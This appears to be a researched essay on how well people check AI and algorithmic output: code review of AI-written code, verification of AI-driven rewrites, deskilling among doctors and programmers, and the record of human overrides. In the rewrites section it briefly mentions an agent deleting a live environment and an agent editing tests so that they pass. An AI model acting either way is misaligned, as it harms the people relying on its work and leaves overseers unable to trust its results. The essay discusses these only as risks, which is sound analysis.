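Some engineers hardly check AI's work. An Amazon engineer told Nolan anonymously that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". TechTarget reports on a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells software for checking code. In the survey, 96% said they did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before saving it to the project. Requiring every developer to check AI-written code would solve the problem only if their checks caught the faults.

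Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automated tests fail in two, and had a silent fault, which the tests did not catch, in the other two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

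Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In most of the other cases they had checked the code but not in a way that exposed the fault:

| What participants did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault from that evidence | 30 |
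| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two faults without such a targeted check, one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error. Entering a $100 charge and a $100 refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero, but participants had to think of that test themselves.

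In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a manager learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing what they found.

Programming skill helped too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. This supports assigning code reviews to senior engineers, but even the advanced group left 43% of the silent faults unfixed. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

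After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, which fits Bahner's finding that people check more thoroughly after seeing a machine fail, although practice may also have helped. The benefit of a visible failure may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this result needs repeating with a larger group.

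Engineers who will be woken at night if their own product fails probably check code more carefully than the participants did. One participant admitted putting in less effort because the stakes felt low. But the participants had to check only one short function, while changes to a real product can be much longer and affect code the reviewer has never seen.

### Rewrites that nobody had time to read

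The strongest evidence that software doesn't need line-by-line human review comes from two large rewrites in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, which runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, the engineer would need 1,070 hours to read a new version of the same length, far more than the 264 hours in 11 days.

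GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer said the AI bill was about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team one or two years. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 40 working weeks to read the new code.

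When engineers rewrite a program, they have a working original to compare it with, which most programming lacks. They can give both versions the same input and investigate any difference in the output, without reading the new code. Suppose a company rewrites a billing program and the new version ignores refunds. For a customer with a $100 charge and a $100 refund, the old program returns a balance of zero and the new one returns $100. As long as a test account includes a refund, the mismatch appears even if nobody thought of refunds as a risk. Engineers therefore do not need to devise a check for that particular fault, which most participants who missed a silent fault never did.

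Existing tests provide a similar check. A test of Bun can be a short JavaScript program with a known correct result. Because it checks Bun's behavior, engineers can reuse it unchanged when they replace the underlying code. Either method can run thousands of checks overnight without becoming less thorough.

Human judgment still mattered in these projects, but much of it came earlier. Over several years, programmers had decided how Bun should behave, fixed what users complained about and turned many of those decisions into tests. The agent had to reproduce the results of those decisions, which is easier to check than whether a new decision is good.

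Amazon has a comparable project, AWS Emulator, which imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. Thousands of AI agents wrote every line of it, according to Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*. It too has a working original, so an engineer can send the same request to both and compare the replies.

Comparing new code with the original treats the original's mistakes as correct and misses any fault that the chosen inputs don't trigger. The agent also must not be able to edit the tests, or it could pass them by making them easier. Code that behaves correctly can still be hard for the next engineer to understand or change. Nolan cites a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which human reviewers would have judged half of the AI solutions that passed a well-known coding test too low in quality to accept. That study dates from early 2026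 or before, so newer models may do better.

Mathematical methods can cover cases that code reviewers and ordinary tests are unlikely to reach. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS technique for finding "one-in-a-million bugs". It combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what a program can do.

None of these methods would have stopped an agent from deleting a live environment it had permission to delete, because they check the code, not the agent's access. They are also less useful for new features, which have no original to compare with. For example, if a customer receives a refund in March for a purchase in February, the company could subtract it from either month's bill. A test can enforce either choice, but someone at the company first has to decide which is right.

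## Loss of skill and critical thinking among doctors, programmers and office workers

Reviewing AI-written code takes programming skill, which people normally gain by writing code. If AI writes the code, current reviewers may lose that skill and their successors may never gain it. In 1983, Bainbridge warned of the same problem in control rooms. Much of the newer evidence comes from medicine, because clinics record what doctors find with and without AI.

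### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. After that, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets. Each had done more than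 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Given the sample sizes, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The before-and-after comparison by Budzyń and colleagues may not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, so the centers had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

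The examinations with AI also give some reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 22.4% of examinations without AI in the same months and 28.4% before the tool arrived. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered both rates.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They would then be losing effort more than ability, which might be easier to reverse. The harm may also have been limited, since the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were rare in both periods.

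### Norwegian doctors after the tool was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

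The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

This is evidence against a lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a temporary one. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is removed.

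The Norwegian study could also have missed a real decline. Its results for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. It did not count polyps under 5 millimeters, so it would have missed any decline in doctors' ability to spot them. Overall, there is weak evidence that AI permanently damages experienced doctors' skills, and somewhat better evidence that it makes them temporarily less careful.

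### Radiologists who received wrong advice

Doctors also need their own skill when the AI is on but wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of 40 wrong. The results appear in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review:

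| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many ratings right as the least experienced, but they still got over half wrong. A hospital that judged its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would see little reason to pay for experience.

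A 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that experience gave more protection than in Dratsch's study. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in brain arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. The results may differ because this AI marked a particular spot, which an expert could inspect and dismiss, while Dratsch's radiologists saw only a rating for the whole image.

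People can also have the right answer and not act on it. In a 2026 simulation study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and then recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI's mistaken risk estimate.

These experiments measured reliance only once, so they can't show that AI had weakened anyone's skill. But they do show how much skill matters when the AI errs, and therefore what a hospital would lose if its junior doctors never gained that skill.

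### The Swedish screening trial

The advice in Dratsch's study was wrong 30% of the time by design, so we can learn little from it about how doctors perform with a good system in ordinary use. The best evidence on that comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, the AI scored each mammogram's risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them.

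The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has a clear screening and before her next one is due (or within two years of her last). They are often aggressive, and the screening missed some of them.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
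| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The numbers in the first row follow from the two rows below it. They match the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which also found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

The drop from 93 interval cancers to 82 could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it did. It is less clear how much the extra detection helped patients. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

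Even so, the MASAI trial is strong evidence in favor of AI. It had far more patients than the colonoscopy studies, and its random assignment rules out the kinds of changes that make the Polish results hard to interpret. But it did not test how well the radiologists could read mammograms without AI afterward. They had presumably also learned to read them without AI, so the trial can't show how well the same system would work in 20 years with radiologists who had always had it.

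### Better results with less skill in reserve

AI can improve a clinic's results even if it makes the doctors worse at working without it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients without AI and 36% with it. That eight-point gain is about the average in 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Suppose also that after a year of using AI, the doctors' unaided rate falls to 22%, as in Poland, and that the AI is out of service for 1% of patients.

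The clinic will find adenomas in 3,586 of 10,000 patients, compared with 2,800 if it had never bought the AI. Because the doctors have lost skill, they will miss adenomas in six patients whom they would once have diagnosed, all on days when the AI is down. The AI would have to be unavailable for more than half of all patients before the clinic found adenomas in fewer patients than it used to.

To preserve their skill, doctors would do better to practice on recorded examinations, where a missed adenoma harms nobody, than to work without the AI for 5% of patients. If working without it kept their unaided rate at 28%, the clinic would prevent the six missed diagnoses during outages but cause 40 during practice.

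The example assumes that the AI's benefit is real and doesn't shrink as the doctors' skill does. Budzyń and colleagues question the first assumption. Doctors in the randomized trials also switched between working with and without AI. If this made them less careful without AI, the trials compared AI with an artificially poor standard and exaggerated its benefit. In the Polish centers, detection with AI never reached the level seen before AI was introduced, so there may have been no gain to offset the loss.

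### What office workers report about critical thinking

Office work has no equivalent of an adenoma detection rate, so researchers have often asked people about their own thinking. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They defined critical thinking by Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used classification of learning goals that lists six activities: recalling facts, understanding ideas, applying them to new problems, breaking problems into parts, combining ideas, and evaluating ideas or work against criteria. A clerk who reads an unusual invoice might recall the payment rules, work out which one applies and then judge whether the supplier's explanation is good enough.

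The participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. Most kinds of thinking seemed to take less effort with AI, but some of the effort shifted to other parts of the work. For example, 111 people said AI made it easier to gather information, while 56 said they had to work harder to verify it. One of the 56, a lawyer, had found that ChatGPT made up material that supported whatever point the user was making.

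This survey can't show that AI weakens critical thinking, though people often cite it as evidence. Participants answered only once, and detecting a decline requires a comparison with an earlier time or with similar people who don't use AI. The survey also measured effort, which can fall while ability stays the same. The link between confidence in AI and reduced effort may not mean that trust makes people think less, because they may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought.

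Participants in Lee and colleagues' survey did not always judge their own thinking reliably. The researchers noticed that some confused an easier task with easier thinking, often when they were happy with the AI's answer. Most of the programmers who missed a silent fault in Dissanayake's experiment were also confident in their work. Lee and colleagues' survey is more useful for showing where employees admit they have stopped checking. They tended to skip critical thinking on tasks they considered unimportant or outside their job.

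### Programmers learning with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and the other half had only web search and the instructions. Afterward, everyone took a quiz without AI.

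The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research and sells AI coding tools. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

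The gap between people who coded with and without AI was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The group without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

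Some people learned well with AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using it:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
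| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Participants who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and were slightly faster. Those who kept asking it to fix their code had the lowest scores and took the longest. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. A company could test whether asking for explanations helps by randomly assigning new employees either to do that or to use AI however they like.

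Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last for months. Someone who needed Trio every day might soon catch up. But the participants used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, which need less human participation.

### When lost skill matters

The risk of losing a skill depends on how soon people would need it compared with how long they would take to recover it. If an accounts office's software fails for a day and the clerks have forgotten how to process invoices by hand, most payments can wait, but a doctor whose AI fails during a colonoscopy needs the skill immediately. If a supplier gives six months' notice that it will withdraw a tool, experienced staff may have time to relearn the work. One reading of the Polish results is that doctors were temporarily less careful,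 a problem that might even correct itself.

An AI tool that gives wrong answers while appearing to work is more dangerous than one that stops, because people don't know when to fall back on their own skill. Reviewers therefore need that skill on every case. Practice for outages does not help much with this, so doctors also need practice on cases where the AI is running but wrong.

Skill that people never gained is harder to replace than skill that has faded. A company may not notice the problem for years, because its senior staff can still catch the errors that its juniors miss. Once the senior staff leave, the company may end up where Ford did after cutting experienced engineers, but with fewer former employees to call back.

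AI may not stop juniors from learning, though. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were no worse after using it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could have produced the result.

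These doctors may have fared better than the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study because they got a different kind of help. A colonoscopy tool marks a possible polyp, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, examine the spot and decide what it is. Each mark also shows the trainee something they might have overlooked. A coding assistant can supply the whole answer, leaving a learner with nothing to work out. If this explanation is right, a company could let AI comment on a junior programmer's code before letting it write the code for them.

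Another option is to ask juniors to do some work without AI, but they may not comply. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next run, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved this by switching recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

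People have long worried about new tools. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing, the abbot Trithemius to printing and arithmetic teachers to calculators. Few companies would now pay accountants to practice long division, because practicing a skill that nobody will need takes time away from other work. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code writing out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less than understanding how a system fits together.

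The comparison with calculators is limited because a calculator is almost never wrong, so nobody has to review its answers. Current AI makes enough mistakes that someone often has to review its work. But the reviewer does not necessarily need every skill that the AI has replaced. For example, the engineers behind Bun could compare a rewritten program's output with the original's, which takes much less skill than reading the code.

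Even debugging may become less important. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools took over much of the code review, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. If AI finds and fixes its own errors more reliably than people can, a programmer who never learned to debug by hand may be no worse off than an accountant who can't do long division. Companies that stop teaching debugging now are relying on AI to reach that point before anyone knows whether it will, and their decision is hard to reverse because experienced programmers take years to train.

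A company can make a safer choice by asking what its staff would need to know to recognize a bad result. Accounting software has freed accountants from adding columns of figures by hand, but they still need to notice when a total can't be right, such as $4 million for office stationery.

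## When overruling or checking a machine improves results

An accountant who rejects a $4 million total for office stationery is overruling the software, and is almost certainly right. Most overrides are less clear-cut, such as when a recruiter likes an applicant who did badly on a test, or a sales planner feels that next month's forecast is too low. Psychologists have compared human judgment with statistical prediction since the mid-20th century, and researchers have more recently tracked the outcomes of thousands of overrides inside companies and public agencies.

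### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared clinical prediction of what a person will do, in which an expert considers the facts and forms a judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts by the same rule every time. About 20 direct comparisons existed by that year, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

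In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. When accuracy is equal, the formula is still the better choice for most companies because it costs less to run.

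The formula does better partly because it always gives the same result for the same file, while an expert may reach different conclusions on different days. Experts also tend to give vivid information too much weight. In the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

These results apply to predictions that people make repeatedly, with a clear outcome and enough past cases to build a formula, such as whether an applicant will stay in a job for six months. They are of little use in deciding whether a company should enter a new market, because that question usually doesn't meet these conditions.

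### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule a formula. He imagined one that predicts whether a professor will go to the movies on a given evening. The formula is usually right, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Researchers now use "broken-leg cue" to mean a rare, decisive fact that a person knows and the model does not take into account. The fact has to be rare because a formula could account for a common one, and decisive because a weak hint would not outweigh everything the formula already uses.

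People too often think they have found an exception that justifies overruling a formula. In a 1989 review, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to depart from a formula make more bad corrections than good ones.

Almost every case has something unusual. Suppose an applicant for a call-center job once ran a restaurant. One recruiter will think this person is good with angry customers, and another will think they'll be bored within a month. Both are plausible, but neither is close to decisive. The test may also have included questions about work experience, in which case the recruiter is counting it twice.

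Experience doesn't correct the habit of overruling hiring tests as well as one would expect, because a manager who hires someone against a test's recommendation sees how that person does but never how the rejected applicant would have done. If the new employee is adequate, the manager feels vindicated, even if the rejected applicant would have been excellent.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

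Something like this seems to have happened at 15 companies whose hiring was examined in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015). The companies were filling simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. Turnover was a serious problem, with the median worker leaving after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were spent in paid training.

The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings and could hire whomever they liked. Because different locations adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

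The researchers then measured how often managers overruled the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool was not hired, and they divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. This rate averaged 22%. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, managers who made more of them should have hired better workers.

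Managers who frequently overruled the hiring test ended up with worse hires. Among managers at the same location who were choosing from similar applicants, those with an exception rate (how often they overruled the test) one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The difference in length of stay between hires by managers at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exception rate was about 15%, or roughly two weeks for a typical worker.

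A weakness of this comparison is that Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who had received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would therefore appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers kept only the pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens hired this way stayed 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, though the 4% difference could be due to chance.

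Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, which the companies had recorded for about a quarter of the hires. These data therefore don't suggest that managers were giving up some loyalty to get faster workers.

None of the companies hired on test results alone, so these findings do not show that they should have. The 25% gain is for managers who had the test and could overrule it, compared with managers who had no test. The jobs were simple and solitary, and the recruiters did not generally supervise the people they hired. A manager choosing a colleague for complicated teamwork might know more about the candidates that a test cannot measure.

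### Changes to sales forecasts

Sales forecasting is a cleaner test because the company soon learns how much it sold and can compare that with both the software's forecast and the planner's. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. At three of the four, planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average.

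*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper by the same team, describes how the changes came about. The software first projected each product's sales from its history. Staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production then met to review the results and share information about promotions, customers and the weather. A supermarket's upcoming half-price sale was a real broken-leg cue because the planners had it in their calendars but the software had no information about it.

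But the planners also changed forecasts when nothing special was happening. The food manufacturer changed 92% of its forecasts, too many for all of them to involve exceptional circumstances. The makers of drugs and household products changed more than 60%. The retailer, which had many more forecasts to review, changed only 14% for one group of products and 8% for another.

Larger changes to a forecast tended to bring larger gains in accuracy, while smaller ones often made it worse. A planner who doubles a forecast has probably heard about something specific and has to defend the number to the rest of the meeting, whereas one who adds 3% may just be reacting to last month's sales. In experiments that the working paper reviews, people tended to see patterns in random ups and downs, which supports this explanation. In one of those experiments, people kept adjusting forecasts even while a screen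 showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

A small change can't make any one forecast much worse. The main harm is probably that everyone in the meeting spends time on it that they could have spent on the few products with a promotion coming up.

Upward changes were much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast, and planners moved the number in the wrong direction more often when they raised it. Fildes and colleagues attributed this to a general bias toward optimism. Upward changes were also larger on average, at 57.5% compared with 21.7% for cuts at the three manufacturers, but a few huge increases raised that average, and the median increase was only about 20%.

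Besides optimism, office politics may be part of the explanation. In a survey at a multinational company, cited in the working paper, 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts. A sales manager who has promised growth has a reason to want a high number, as did the Zillow managers who allegedly raised offers to buy more homes. Cutting a forecast means delivering bad news, so a planner may do it only with solid evidence.

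A company could act on these findings at little expense by refusing changes below a certain size and asking anyone who raises a forecast to name the event that justifies the increase. After a year, it would know which kinds of events had made raising the forecast worthwhile.

Retail merchants, the employees who decide what stores carry, also have a mixed record. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car replacement parts chain, comparing results when merchants could and could not override a data-driven tool. Overrides lowered profitability by almost 6% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant who knows the trade has more to add than with an old product, where the tool has years of data and overruling it mostly adds noise.

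### Child-welfare staff and bail judges

The clearest evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes in ordinary work comes from child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect use software that scores each family's risk to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of those scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the records to examine how the staff had responded.

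Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. This is a much better result than laboratory experiments on automation bias would suggest. One likely reason is that the staff had heard the allegation from the caller and could look at the family's records, and they needed that information for their job anyway. Students in the flight simulator, by contrast, had to make a separate effort to look at the gauges.

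The study shows that staff could tell bad scores from good ones to some extent. It doesn't show that children were safer as a result, or that staff caught most of the errors. The software was also fairly new, so the staff had learned to do the work without it.

Judges deciding on bail did worse. In many American courts, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released, and the judge can overrule it. The quality of those decisions is hard to measure because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed a way around this that relies on similar cases going to judges who differ in how readily they release people.

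The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they used more of the relevant information it lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

This suggests that a company should find out which of its employees make good overrides, since the average can hide a few who do. It could track how often each reviewer is right and give the best ones more freedom, but it would need many decisions from each reviewer to do this fairly. Suppose 50 reviewers each overrule the software 20 times by guessing, with an even chance of being right each time. About three of them will be right at least 14 times by luck. If the company gave those three more freedom, their later overrides would still be right only about half the time.

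### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. They set out to find where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they largely agreed. Both thought intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough that some signs predict what will happen, and the person must have had a long time to learn those signs, with prompt and clear feedback.

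A nurse who looks after premature babies may sense that one is getting an infection before the test results arrive. Infections have early signs, and the nurse learns within a day or so whether the suspicion was right. Someone who picks stocks also gets plenty of feedback, but share prices are so hard to predict that the feedback teaches little. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel just as sure in the second situation as in the first.

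The field studies mostly fit this pattern. Hoffman's recruiters filled jobs where it is hard to predict who will leave, and they did not work with the people they chose. Bail judges never learn how the people they jailed would have behaved if released. Sales planners see sales figures for every product within weeks, and on average they improved the forecasts at three of four companies. Allegheny County's staff are harder to classify, because a wrong decision about a family may not come to light for years. As with Ford's veteran engineers, information that the software lacked probably helped them more than any trained instinct.

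Kahneman and Klein also described two kinds of settings where algorithms are most likely to beat people. In very unpredictable settings, the useful signs are so weak that people miss them or apply them inconsistently. In very predictable ones, almost any competent person would get the answer right, but people's attention sometimes lapses. Routine payments are mostly in the second group. Human judgment therefore has the most to contribute somewhere between these extremes.

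### When a person and an AI work together

In the examples so far, a person corrected a fairly simple formula or model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

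The right comparison depends on what the company is deciding. If it employs clerks and might buy software for them, it should compare clerks who have the software with clerks who don't. If it already has the software and is deciding whether to pay someone to check it, it should compare the software alone with the software checked by a person. Many studies leave out this second comparison.

The average also hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced results better than either. Where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same setup and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

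| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person with the final say can change the AI's accuracy only by replacing some of its answers. Out of 100 birds, the AI alone got 27 wrong and the pair got 10 wrong, so people corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. With the hotel reviews, they introduced four more errors than they corrected. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are better at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely spot a fake review has no good way of knowing which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

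The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI tended to lower performance when the task was to choose among fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a loan. Results were significantly better than that when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but the gain in those tasks could have been due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision, as in many companies. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start.

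That analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. People with AI again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

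That last finding rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the other experiments never tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the newer studies show the same pattern and overlap very little with the old ones, so the first result probably wasn't a fluke.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could be responsible. Explanations from the AI were also linked to larger gains over people working alone, but the 2024 analysis had found no such benefit, so it is too early to rely on this result.

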